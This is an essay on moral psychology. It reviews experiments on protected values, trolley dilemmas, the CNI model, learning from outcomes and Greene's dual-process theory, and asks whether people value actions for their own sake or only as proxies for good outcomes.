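Bénabou and Tirole explain how concern for self-image could make someone who cares only about consequences appear to follow a firm principle. People are unsure of their own values, so they judge themselves partly by what they do. A woman who breaks a promise for €4 gives herself evidence that she is the sort of person who breaks promises. If she finds that belief painful, or thinks it will make her behave worse in future, she has a reason to keep her word even when nobody else will know.

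People sometimes protect their self-image even when this worsens the outcome they are supposed to care about. In 2007 Dana, Weber and Kuang let participants choose between two payments without showing them how each would affect another player. They could find out for free by pressing a button. Many chose not to look and took the larger payment for themselves, although most people in a comparison group who could see the effects chose the fair option. Someone who cared about the other player would have wanted to know. These participants seem to have avoided looking so that they wouldn't see themselves as selfish.

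A person's low opinion of herself after breaking a promise follows from breaking it. In that sense self-image is an outcome, and anyone who adds it to the list can explain all these experiments without giving actions any value of their own. The drawback is that it could explain almost anything. Most people who value an action for its own sake will also think less of themselves if they fail to do it, so a preference about actions will nearly always come with a matching preference about self-image. (Counting the action itself as part of the outcome would have the same drawback.)

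It also matters why her opinion of herself would fall. Vanberg makes this point about guilt. He accepts that people may keep promises to avoid guilt, and says the real disagreement is about what causes it. If she feels guilty about disappointing her partner, the promise mattered to her only because of the partner's feelings. If she feels guilty about breaking her word even when the partner loses nothing by it, she already minds breaking her word, and the guilt is a sign of that.

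The one good reply left to a defender of the proxy view is that the woman might think less of herself because someone who breaks promises when it's harmless will probably also break them when it hurts people. Her self-image would then be a forecast of how much harm she will do, and she should stop minding a harmless broken promise once she is convinced that it doesn't predict how she will behave when somebody could get hurt. If she would still rather keep the promise, her reason isn't worry about what sort of person she will turn out to be.

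## Do moral judgements change when the expected outcomes change?

The promise experiment held the outcome steady, but researchers can also make it better or worse and see whether people's judgements change. Even a terminal preference can be outweighed when the stakes are high, so we need to know whether judgements change as much as the expected outcomes do, not just whether they change.

### Values that people say have no price

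Many people say that no benefit could justify certain acts. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call a value protected if people refuse to trade it for other things, especially money. Researchers usually identify these values by asking about an act, such as causing a fish species to go extinct. Participants can say that they don't object to it, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is unacceptable however great the benefits. Anyone who picks the last answer has a protected value.

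Baron and Spranca thought that these values come from rules about actions. If so, people should care about their own part in the act, and the amount of damage should matter little to them. In five studies, both tendencies went together with refusing to make trade-offs, as did anger at the idea of a trade-off and wishful thinking that none was necessary. The pattern held even when the experimenters couldn't tell which values people were answering about, so participants weren't just trying to look committed.

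Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of people with a protected value for forests, who tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. These people also tend to say that they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't affect the share price or anyone else's behaviour. The second answer is hard to explain on the proxy view, because buying the shares wouldn't harm the forests.

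Baron and Leshner then tested how firmly people hold such values. They asked 49 people to imagine that they were regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might bring a benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, but it might also do harm, such as wiping out a wild plant. For some combinations of harm and benefit, people said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not even then. Taken literally, this rules out any risk. But when the benefit was certain, they often approved the wheat anyway if the risk was small:

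| Chance of harm | Approved, among cases with a protected value | Approved, among cases without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

Because people might treat a chance of 1 in 10,000,000 as no chance at all, Baron and Leshner ran another experiment in which they varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. People became less willing to allow a harm as the number of occurrences rose from 1 to 125, and they found no reliable difference in this effect between protected values and others. So people who say that the amount doesn't matter still respond to it. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held".

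This is good evidence that few people have an absolute rule about these things, but not that they care only about results. The people with protected values approved the wheat much less often at every level of risk. They may have cared more about plants, but they may also have given some weight to the act of endangering plants.

### How the question changes the answer

A second difficulty is that people can seem more or less sensitive to outcomes depending on how researchers ask. In one standard problem, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 other species downstream. Participants say whether they would open the dam, then give the largest number of species they would be willing to lose by opening it. Someone who cared only about the number of surviving species would accept any loss below 20. Using problems of this kind, Ritov and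 Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values were especially reluctant to do harm by acting.

Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave this problem and two similar ones to 74 students. Half of them answered in the usual format, by naming a number. The others answered five yes-or-no questions about whether they would open the dam if doing so killed off 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. Students with more protected values accepted smaller losses in the usual format (a correlation of −0.57) but larger losses in the yes-or-no format (0.38).

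A different group of only 37 students answered in each format, so nobody contradicted themselves. Still, it is striking that the relationship reversed. Bartels and Medin suggest that the usual format makes people think about whether to do harm at all, while a list of numbers implies that some trade-off is reasonable and makes them compare results. They borrow an analogy from Daniel Kahneman. Someone may refuse to sell an heirloom at any price, but if she does decide to sell it, her respect for it will make her hold out for the best price.

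Baron had a different worry, that a student could get the highest possible score for sensitivity to results by saying yes to all five questions, even if he just liked to act and ignored the numbers. Still, people who care about fish would plausibly have strong reasons both to avoid killing any and to save as many as possible. Reynolds and Conway similarly found that distress at suffering pulled people in both directions. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) even found that protected values went with a felt duty to act more often than with a prohibition on acting. So someone who says that a species is beyond price may be expressing a strong wish for it to survive rather than a rule against harming it.

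Comparing options side by side also seems to reduce the influence of rules. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged a harmful decision on its own, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they judged both options together, the total harm affected their approval, but whether someone caused or allowed the harm no longer did.

### Doubts about whether the plan will work

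Changing the results in a story should change people's judgements only if they believe the story. Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), ran seven studies with 968 participants. Even when a story stated that an action would have a particular result, participants often substituted their own estimates of how likely that result was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. Shou and Song, in *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (2017), found that participants had different beliefs about the probable outcomes in a case like the switch and a case like the footbridge, and that these beliefs were related to their choices.

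Someone who cares only about the number of survivors may still refuse to push the man if she doubts that his body would stop the trolley. If the probability of stopping it is p, pushing him saves 5p lives on average and kills one person. She should therefore refuse if she thinks the chance is below 20%, as many people reasonably might. Standard scoring would classify her refusal as a deontological answer.

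Such doubts probably explain only part of the resistance to pushing, since personal force still mattered after Greene and colleagues adjusted for them.

### Raising the number saved

In *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023), participants read that Harry could save some people from a terrorist attack with a plan that required the death of a bystander. Each of the 110 participants saw one version of the plan and rated how confident they were that Harry should or shouldn't carry it out:

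| Harry's plan | Said he should carry it out |
|---|---|
| Kill 99 people to save 100 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 80% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 81% |

Every version saves more people than it kills. If everyone either approved any plan that saved more lives than it took or rejected killing under any circumstances, about the same share should have approved the first three plans. The groups were small, but the gap between 27% and 80% is too large to be chance, so many people must accept killing for some gains but not for others.

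People also seem to respond to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rather than the difference. Among other participants, approval was 49% for killing 1 to save 2, 48% for killing 10 to save 20, and 59% for killing 100 to save 200. These figures did not reliably differ, although the first plan saves a net 1 life and the last saves a net 100.

In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues interpret these results to mean that people think the bystander has a right not to be killed, but that this right can be overridden if enough people would otherwise die. Philosophers who hold this view usually imagine a catastrophe, such as the loss of a city, but many participants were willing to override the right to prevent much smaller losses.

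The people who approved only when Harry saved the larger number seem to give special weight to what Harry himself does. Nelkin and colleagues rejected the alternative explanation that people see killing as an especially bad outcome, whoever does it, because the terrorists would be killing people too. If Harry does nothing, there will be at least two killings, and if he acts there will be one. Someone who wanted as few killings as possible should therefore approve as readily when he saves two people as when he saves a hundred.

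However, doubts about the plan could produce the same answers. Suppose that a woman cares only about how many people live, but isn't sure that Harry's plan will work. She should approve it if

chance of success × number saved > number killed

which is the same as

number saved ÷ number killed > 1 ÷ chance of success

A person who cares only about how many lives are saved may still doubt that a plan to save them will work. If she gives it a 90% chance, she will refuse to kill 99 people to save 100, because she expects to save only 90. If she gives it a 40% chance, she will also refuse to kill one person to save two, but she will still kill one to save a hundred. Her answers depend on the ratio of people saved to people killed, not on the difference between them, as in the experiment. She seems to believe in a right not to be killed that can be outweighed by saving enough lives, although she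 doesn't. A person who was sure the plan would work but minded each killing as much as two or three other deaths would also answer like this.

In the stories, the plan will "certainly" work, but the 2018 studies suggest that people don't always believe this. The results are therefore much clearer evidence that people don't absolutely prohibit killing than that they give weight to the act itself.

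### Risks that ought to be equivalent

Other experiments changed the stated probabilities. In one by Ryazanov and colleagues, Bob can destroy a stray missile before it hits a house, but the explosion may kill people in a field below. The 616 participants were about as willing to take a 1% chance of killing 100 people as to kill one person for certain. This is what we should expect on the proxy view, since one person dies on average in both cases.

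A further 603 people considered cases in which the explosion would definitely kill someone, but the missile might miss the house. The researchers raised the number of people in the house as they lowered the chance of a hit, so that firing the rocket always saved the same number on average. This time the probability made a large difference, with 84% thinking Bob should fire when the missile was certain to hit and 40% when it had a 1% chance of hitting. General doubts about the plan can't easily explain this, because they would reduce the expected number saved by the same proportion in both cases.

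People may prefer a certain gain to a gamble, as they often do with money, or they may think a killing needs to achieve something. If the missile has a 1% chance of hitting the house, 99 times out of 100 Bob will have killed somebody to save people who were never going to die.

Nelkin and colleagues report that participants were confident that someone should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0% to 25% to save two people, but thought he shouldn't raise it from 75% to 100%, although either change adds one expected death. When participants had to choose between raising the risk from 0% to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, they had no clear preference. The first change adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2, so anyone who was minimising deaths should have clearly preferred the second.

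People seem to think making a death certain is much worse than making it likely, perhaps because they see the first as killing and the second as taking a risk. But Nelkin and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories of rights don't explain the pattern either, so it is better evidence against the idea that people calculate expected deaths than for any particular rule.

### When some harm is unavoidable

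In the experiments so far, people could usually refuse to do any harm. Berman and Kupor (2020) removed this option for some of the 2,152 participants in the six studies of *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*.

In one study, some participants chose between feeding 100 families without damaging the rainforest and feeding 500 by razing one acre of it. For the others, the first plan razed one acre and the second razed two. Both groups therefore had to decide whether to destroy one more acre to feed 400 more families. When people could leave the forest alone, 46% chose to destroy the extra acre. When they had to destroy at least one acre anyway, 78% did. Three other studies had similar results:

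| The extra harm and benefit | Accepted when harm was avoidable | Accepted when some harm was unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| End life support for one more dying child to save money for cancer research | 29% | 70% |
| Give $1 more to the opposing political party so that one's own party gets $2 more | 35% | 68% |
| Damage the ozone layer slightly more to feed 3 million more children | 22% | 62% |

In the hospital case, people were more than twice as likely to accept the extra child's death when harm was unavoidable, even though it then saved less money ($49,200 instead of $60,000). The political donations were real, but only for participants who won a raffle.

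People who cared only about results wouldn't behave this way, because the extra harm and benefit were nearly the same, and often exactly the same, in both groups. Nor would people who attached a fixed negative weight to each harmful act. They would mind ending life support for a second child as much as for the first, because it is the same type of act.

The answers make more sense if people mind doing any harm at all. Suppose that feeding 400 more families is worth 5 to someone, that losing an acre of forest costs 2, and that doing any harm costs a further 4. If she can leave the forest alone, destroying an acre is worth

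5 − 2 − 4 = −1

and she refuses. If she has to destroy an acre whatever she chooses, the cost of 4 applies to both plans and makes no difference to her choice. Destroying a second acre is then worth

5 − 2 = 3

and she does it.

Berman and Kupor explain the change slightly differently. They think people who have to break a principle want to make sure they don't break it for nothing. In the ozone study, participants who couldn't avoid harm said they had been more concerned with getting enough benefit in return than with limiting the harm, and those who could avoid harm said the opposite. Participants gave these reasons after choosing, so some may have picked whichever reason fitted their choice.

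A defender of the proxy view could say that the extra weight people give to doing any harm at all reflects the blame that follows. A doctor who has ended one child's life support to save money is already in serious trouble, and doing the same to a second child may not make things much worse for him. This would explain the pattern without assuming that people value actions in themselves, but it fits the anonymous online donations less well.

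The studies also show that many people who say "never" don't hold to it. Of 396 participants, 76% said that no benefit could justify cutting down tropical rainforest trees. Yet 42% of these people then chose to raze an acre to build five water-treatment plants instead of one. When both plans meant losing at least an acre, 67% of them chose the more destructive one. Participants without this protected value were about equally willing in both cases (68% and 74%). People who had said they would never make the trade were thus more willing to accept extra destruction for a greater benefit when some loss was unavoidable.

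In Berman and Kupor's version of the trolley problem, 11 people are on the track. Only 26% of participants would push one man off the bridge to save three of them. A second group had to choose between pushing one man to save three people and pushing two men to save five, and 39% pushed both, although the second man's death saved only two more people. A third group had to choose between pushing one man to save two people and pushing two to save five, and 59% pushed both. Avoiding harm isn't people's only concern, since most still wouldn't push a second man to save two more people. In all three groups, some people on the track would die whatever participants chose, so the difference came from whether participants could avoid killing anyone themselves.

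Another explanation for the trolley and hospital results is that some people may have refused to push simply because they prefer not to intervene. In those cases, people who could avoid doing harm could do so by doing nothing, while people who couldn't avoid it had to act either way. A preference for not intervening can't explain the rainforest and donation results, where everyone chose between two plans, but it is a problem for most research on sacrificial dilemmas.

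### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

Bertram Gawronski and colleagues designed the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model in 2017 to deal with this problem. Participants see four versions of each dilemma. In two of them, acting means doing harm, so a norm forbids it. In the other two, acting means stopping someone else from doing harm, so a norm favours it. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version but not in the other.

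The model assumes that a person's answer follows the consequences with probability C. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person does nothing with probability I. For example, if C is 20%, N is 30% and I is 50%, people should choose to act this often:

| | Benefits outweigh costs | Costs outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | 48% | 28% |
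| A norm favours acting | 72% | 52% |

Reversing the balance of costs and benefits changes the answers by 20 percentage points, which is C. Reversing the norm changes them by 24 points, which is 30% of the 80% of answers that don't follow the consequences. An ordinary trolley dilemma provides only the 48% in the top left, which doesn't show whether the other 52% followed a norm or just preferred to do nothing.

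Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected in 2020 that participants often disagree with the researchers about which result is better or which choice the norm favours. As evidence, they pointed to people who chose options that were supposed to both violate the norm and produce the worse result. If a participant disagrees with the researchers about the costs and benefits, the model will underestimate her sensitivity to consequences. Baron and Goodwin also argued that a preference for harmful inaction is part of what makes people's judgements deontological, and that subtracting this preference is a mistake.

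Even a perfect measure of N wouldn't settle whether people value actions in themselves, because it would show that norms affect their answers but not why they follow those norms. Someone who follows "don't kill" as a reliable shortcut to good outcomes, without checking the results each time, would also have a high N.

### Learning which strategy works

If the man's rule is a shortcut, he should rely on it less after seeing it lead to bad outcomes. Maier, Cheung and Lieder tested this in four experiments with 2,328 people (*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, 2026). Participants faced a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. They saw the outcome of each decision before facing the next dilemma.

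Over 13 choices, people came to rely more on whichever strategy they had seen produce better results, whether that was following rules or cost-benefit reasoning. Participants themselves considered these results morally better, according to UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions*, a summary of a talk by Lieder, so they weren't just learning what the experimenters wanted.

Many participants seem to have learned about the strategies in general, not only about particular actions. This learning also affected a later decision about donating real money and the moral convictions they expressed outside the dilemmas. This transfer is important because it is hard to explain as people having worked out how to do well in a game. Any single result probably has only a small effect, though, as in the wagon experiment by Tahmasebi and colleagues.

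Maier and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the proxy view, which predicts that people will trust a rule less when it leads to bad results. But someone who also dislikes breaking the rule for its own sake could learn in the same way. Suppose that a woman attaches a weight of −3 to breaking a promise. At first, she expects that breaking promises for the greater good will do 2 units of good on average, so breaking one is worth

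2 − 3 = −1

and she keeps her promises. Then she sees cost-benefit reasoning work well several times and comes to expect 5 units of good. Breaking a promise is now worth

5 − 3 = 2

and she breaks it. Her behaviour has changed completely, but she dislikes breaking promises exactly as much as before. All she has learned is that she can trust her predictions more than she thought.

The change in people's moral convictions may be more fundamental than this, since the weight they give to the rule itself could have changed. That would fit the idea that rules acquire value through model-free learning. However, a weight that shrinks after a run of bad results isn't necessarily zero before or after them.

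People may also abandon some rules more quickly than others. In two experiments reported in *Moral decision making on the fly*, participants learned new moral rules from feedback and kept applying them after the feedback stopped, but they chose to maximise utility over following a rule they had learned. Because the rules were new to them, they probably cared little about keeping them. A rule that someone has followed since childhood would be a better test.

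Making the advantage of breaking the rule very small would also help. If people had seen over many trials that breaking a promise reliably does slightly more good than keeping it, those who treated the rule purely as a shortcut to good outcomes should start breaking promises. People who still wanted to keep them would be giving up a result they believed to be better, and doubts about their own predictions would no longer explain why.

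## Do people keep the preference after reflection?

A woman who gives up a slightly better result to keep a promise may later be glad she did, or may wish she cared less about promises. Some philosophers would say she truly values keeping promises only if she is glad. If careful thought would make her drop the preference, they would call it a habit or a mistake.

### Desires that people disown

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. His example is a drug addict who craves the drug but wants to be free of the craving. Frankfurt thought such a man sides with the second desire, so the craving moves him almost like an outside force. David Lewis went further in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), proposing that to value something is to desire to desire it. He counted only the desires a person would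 want to have after imagining the thing as fully as possible.

This view explains the difference between the man who has avoided cafés since a robbery and would gladly be rid of his fear, and the woman who would refuse a cure for her honesty. But people also disown motives that matter deeply to them. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is theft from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, finds he can't, and concludes he is wicked. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck's concern for Jim reflects his character better than his opinions do. Similarly, a convinced consequentialist who can't bring herself to push the man off the footbridge may call this weakness and still object to killing in itself.

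So whether someone minds an act regardless of its results is separate from whether she approves of minding it. Her approval still matters to the proxy view, because people who follow a rule only as a shortcut should lose interest in it once they think clearly about a case where it leads to a worse result. If reflection regularly had this effect, the proxy view would be more plausible whichever definition of "terminal" we use.

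### Greene's two processes

The best-known reason to expect this effect is Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. Greene calls a judgement deontological if people would most naturally defend it by appealing to rights or duties, and consequentialist if they would defend it by weighing costs and benefits impartially. In his theory, quick emotional responses usually produce the first kind and slow, effortful reasoning produces the second. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional response that people rarely overcome, while the thought of throwing a switch sets off a weak one or none. (Cushman's theory replaces this division between emotion and reason with one between stored action values and predicted results.)

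If Greene is right, keeping people's minds busy should interfere with cost-benefit answers. In 2008 he and his colleagues gave 82 students dilemmas like the footbridge case, with or without the added task of watching for certain digits. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* counts the result as a success for the theory because the added task slowed down only the cost-benefit answers, though it didn't make them less common.

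Brain damage had a larger effect. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with 12 healthy people and 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain. People need this region, which is low in the middle of the front of the brain, for normal social emotions. The six patients had largely normal intelligence but little empathy or guilt.

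The three groups gave similar answers to dilemmas like the switch case. They differed on 13 dilemmas that involved direct harm and divided the healthy participants, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people. The patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would, for example, raise 40% approval to 76%. But the patients rejected harmful acts that had no such benefit, such as abandoning a baby because it is a burden.

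These patients still knew the ordinary moral rules, so knowing the rules can't be the only reason other people refuse. Feelings seem to matter too. The patients may have lacked a dislike of killing, but they had also lost much of their empathy, so they may instead have lacked concern for the victim. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018) suggests that people with this damage have trouble foreseeing the effects of their actions and responding to them emotionally. If so, healthy people may refuse partly because they imagine an outcome.

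McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, approved of sacrifices less often than healthy people and had stronger bodily signs of emotion.

A drug experiment produced a similar shift in healthy people. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett and colleagues (2010) raised volunteers' serotonin with the antidepressant citalopram. According to a summary by NEJM, each of the 24 volunteers also took a placebo and a drug that acts on a different brain chemical. On citalopram, they were more likely to call harmful acts forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a bargaining game, where rejecting an offer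 costs the other player money. The drug had a stronger effect on more empathic people. It seems to have made people more reluctant to hurt others, which again could mean that they cared more about their own actions or about the people affected.

### Fast answers that favour the greater good

Greene's claim about speed has found little support in later experiments. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, had about 1,100 people answer either quickly or after a delay. Under time pressure, 48.6% of answers favoured the greater good, compared with 45.3% after a delay. The difference was not statistically significant and went in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction.

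*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. In these studies, researchers tried to encourage or prevent careful thought by setting time limits, distracting or tiring people, or telling them to think carefully. People gave slightly more outcome-based answers with more thought, but the average effect was 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. If half of people would normally accept a sacrifice, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 52%. When Rehren adjusted for studies that had probably gone unpublished because they didn't fit the theory, the estimate fell to about zero.

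These studies mostly compare different people, so they can't show who changes their mind. In the four studies reported in *The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2019), each person answered the same dilemma twice. They first answered quickly while keeping something else in mind, such as a pattern of dots, then answered again with no time limit and nothing to remember. In the vast majority of cases where someone's second answer favoured the greater good, their first answer had too. Some people switched to favouring the greater good after thinking, as Greene's theory would predict, but this was unusual.

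Both kinds of answer can therefore be quick. However, *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* points out a puzzle. Using the CNI model, Gawronski and colleagues found that a distracting task increased only people's preference for inaction. If distraction generally does this, Bago and De Neys's participants should have refused more often in their first answers than in their second.

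Greene has since accepted that sacrificial dilemmas don't create a conflict between a fast process and a slow one. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he still maintains that an emotional process conflicts with a rational one, and considers the studies of brain-damaged patients the strongest evidence for this. Quinlan and Cohen object in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) that researchers usually infer which process someone used from the answer they gave. Someone who tries to weigh harms and benefits but makes a mistake, or who answers at random, can then be classified as deontological.

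Brain scans may also reflect how intuitive an answer seems rather than which moral theory it fits. Kahane and colleagues (2012) included dilemmas in which most people find the rule-following answer less intuitive, such as refusing to tell a white lie that would spare someone pain. Counterintuitive judgements were harder to make and went with more activity in an area linked to emotional conflict, whether they followed a rule or favoured the better outcome. So people might sometimes need to reason to keep a rule, as well as to break one.

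### Better reasoners still dislike doing harm

People who are good at reasoning might have come to care less about the act itself, even if a few more seconds of thought make little difference. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues tested this in eight studies with 4,204 participants, reported in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (2020). They measured reasoning with questionnaires, problem-solving tasks and brain anatomy. In several studies they also used process dissociation to separate concern for the best overall result from aversion to doing harm.

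People who reasoned more, or better, were more likely to favour the greater good but no less averse to doing harm. We would expect this if reasoning strengthens people's motive to save the five without changing their reluctance to push. It fits less well with the proxy view, if that view predicts that good reasoners will recognise the rule as a proxy and stop caring about it. But the studies compare different people, so they don't show how reasoning more would affect one person's preferences. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms in Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, also point to research in which more reflective people were both more inclined to favour the greater good and more averse to doing harm.

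### Looking for reasons

Most of the experiments on load and time pressure changed how much people could think. Ng and colleagues changed what people thought about. They told some participants to follow their gut reactions, and told others to think of reasons that would justify their answers. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, and the researchers used the CNI model to estimate how strongly people's answers followed moral norms:

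| Participants | Norm sensitivity, gut reactions | Norm sensitivity, thinking of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 165 US online workers | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 249 US students | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 329 UK online workers | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Another 174 participants in the British experiment thought about their gut reactions instead of looking for reasons. Their norm sensitivity was 0.59, so just stopping to think doesn't explain the increase. The groups also spent about the same time on the dilemmas once the researchers had excluded unusually slow participants. When Ng and colleagues combined the three experiments, sensitivity to consequences was 0.26 whether or not people had looked for reasons.

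The effect is reliable but smaller than it may look in the table. Looking for reasons changed approval rates by only about 2 percentage points in each of the four types of dilemma. In the type that includes trolley cases, approval fell from 41% to 39%, which could be chance. The effect on norm sensitivity also shrank considerably when the researchers left out some dilemmas with known problems.

It is also unclear why looking for reasons made people keep more closely to norms. They may have thought more about duties, or about the wider damage that breaking a norm can do, which is a reason based on outcomes. They also knew they would have to explain themselves afterwards, and may have chosen answers that would make a good impression. Still, Greene's theory gives no reason to expect reflection to have this effect.

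People seem even less likely to change their minds if they consider the reasons after answering. Ng and colleagues describe experiments by Stanley and others in which participants judged a dilemma and then evaluated arguments for their chosen option, the other option or both. Participants rarely changed their decision. This could mean that their preferences were firm, or just that people don't like to reverse themselves.

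### Should people discount their refusals?

Greene also makes an argument that might persuade someone to stop endorsing her refusal to push, whatever process produced it. People object to pushing the man off the footbridge partly because it involves personal force, but Greene argues that it shouldn't matter morally whether a killer uses his own muscles or a trapdoor. He concludes that we should give less weight to refusals that depend on this difference, and more to cost-benefit reasoning.

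Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that this argument does not depend on the brain data. The claim that personal force is morally irrelevant is a moral judgement, which no brain scan could establish. Anyone who accepts that claim already has a reason to distrust the refusal, whichever part of the brain produces it. Berker added that cost-benefit judgements might be the faulty ones if they ignore features that matter, and that deciding this would also require a moral argument. Greene agrees that he needs a moral premise, but thinks hardly anyone would deny the one he uses.

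Reaching an answer slowly also does not by itself make it better, because a person can deliberate carefully about how to excuse what she already wants to do. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) criticises researchers for treating deliberate thinking as correct by definition.

Berker's objection is about which judgements people should trust, but it also affects what we can expect reflection to change. Suppose a man refuses to push someone off a bridge but would use a trapdoor, and Greene points this out to him. If he agrees that the difference is silly, he might stop objecting to the pushing itself, but he might equally decide that he was wrong about the trapdoor. Greene's argument also doesn't affect any objection he has to using a death as a means. In the earlier experiments, using a death as a means lowered people's ratings even when no personal force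 was involved.

### Judging without knowing who you will be

In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman asked people to imagine being one of the people affected by a decision without knowing which one. In the footbridge dilemma, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if the man falls and a 1 in 6 chance if he doesn't. Participants said what they would want in this position, then judged the ordinary version.

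In seven experiments with 6,261 people, those who had done the exercise were more likely to favour the greater good. This held for the footbridge case, a medical dilemma, a policy on self-driving cars and a real-money choice between charities. Working out probabilities or taking another person's perspective didn't explain the effect. Similarly, people in the vaccination study became less attached to inaction after considering what the person at risk would want.

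Looking at the case impartially must therefore make people less likely to refuse to push. But the exercise doesn't address a terminal preference about one's own actions, because it asks people to imagine being any of the six who might die, and never the person who has to push. Someone could sincerely want a stranger to push if she might be one of the six, and still not want to do the pushing herself. Many participants still rejected pushing when they returned to the ordinary version.

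### Philosophers

Perhaps these exercises are too short to count as serious reflection. Professional philosophers have often spent years thinking about such cases, and they still distinguish pushing from switching. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 56% accepted or leaned towards not pushing the man, and 22% accepted or leaned towards pushing him. For the switch, 63% favoured turning the trolley and 13% opposed it. Most of them were answering as moral theorists, so their answers are better evidence of what people can endorse after long thought than of what they want.

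Philosophers' judgements can also depend on the order in which they consider cases, which shouldn't matter to anyone with a settled view. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of cases to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied which case came first. The order affected the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them may have been adjusting their principles to fit judgements that the experiment had just shifted.

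In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more reflection would reduce the effects of order and wording. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. Rehren records 2,686 participants. Those told to think took longer to answer, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who considered themselves experts on the issue or who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

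People remain divided after reflection. Reflection doesn't reliably remove the preference, and it can strengthen or weaken it slightly depending on what people think about. Someone who looks for reasons she could give to others may follow norms a little more closely, while someone who imagines being any of the victims may care a little more about the total number of deaths. Anyone who defines a terminal preference as one that survives reflection therefore also has to say which kind of reflection counts.

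The evidence counts against a simple version of the proxy view, in which people would drop their rules about actions if they stopped to think. It is weaker evidence that they endorse caring about actions in themselves, because participants in these experiments judged cases but were not asked whether they were glad to have the preference behind their judgments. A woman who still refuses to push the man after an hour's thought may endorse her aversion to killing, or she may have failed to get rid of it. To find out, we would have to assure her that she would never be in a position to kill anyone, then ask whether she would take a pill that removed the aversion.

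## What an account of human values in terms of outcomes has to explain

A woman who would refuse such a pill seems to mind killing for its own sake, but someone who believes that all human values concern outcomes can easily account for her. If she pushes the man off the footbridge, five people live, but she has also killed someone. If the fact that she killed counts as part of the outcome, her refusal is a preference about outcomes.

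Philosophers call this consequentializing, and they usually do it to moral theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses "outcome" in a broad sense that includes everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, so the outcome of breaking a promise includes the broken promise. James Dreier's method is to take whatever makes an action wrong according to a theory and count it as a bad consequence of that action. The method works just as well on a description of what someone wants, if we rank outcomes as less preferred instead of worse.

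An account of values in terms of outcomes has to let people rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose that Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If a broken promise is equally bad whoever breaks it, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. Intuitively, he shouldn't. Amartya Sen and others dealt with this by giving each person a separate ranking. Abe prefers the world in which he keeps his promise, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises, while a bystander may prefer the world in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. Portmore (2021) argues in *Consequentializing Constraints* that personal rankings can explain constraints like this one better than Nozick's idea that constraints limit how anyone may pursue a goal.

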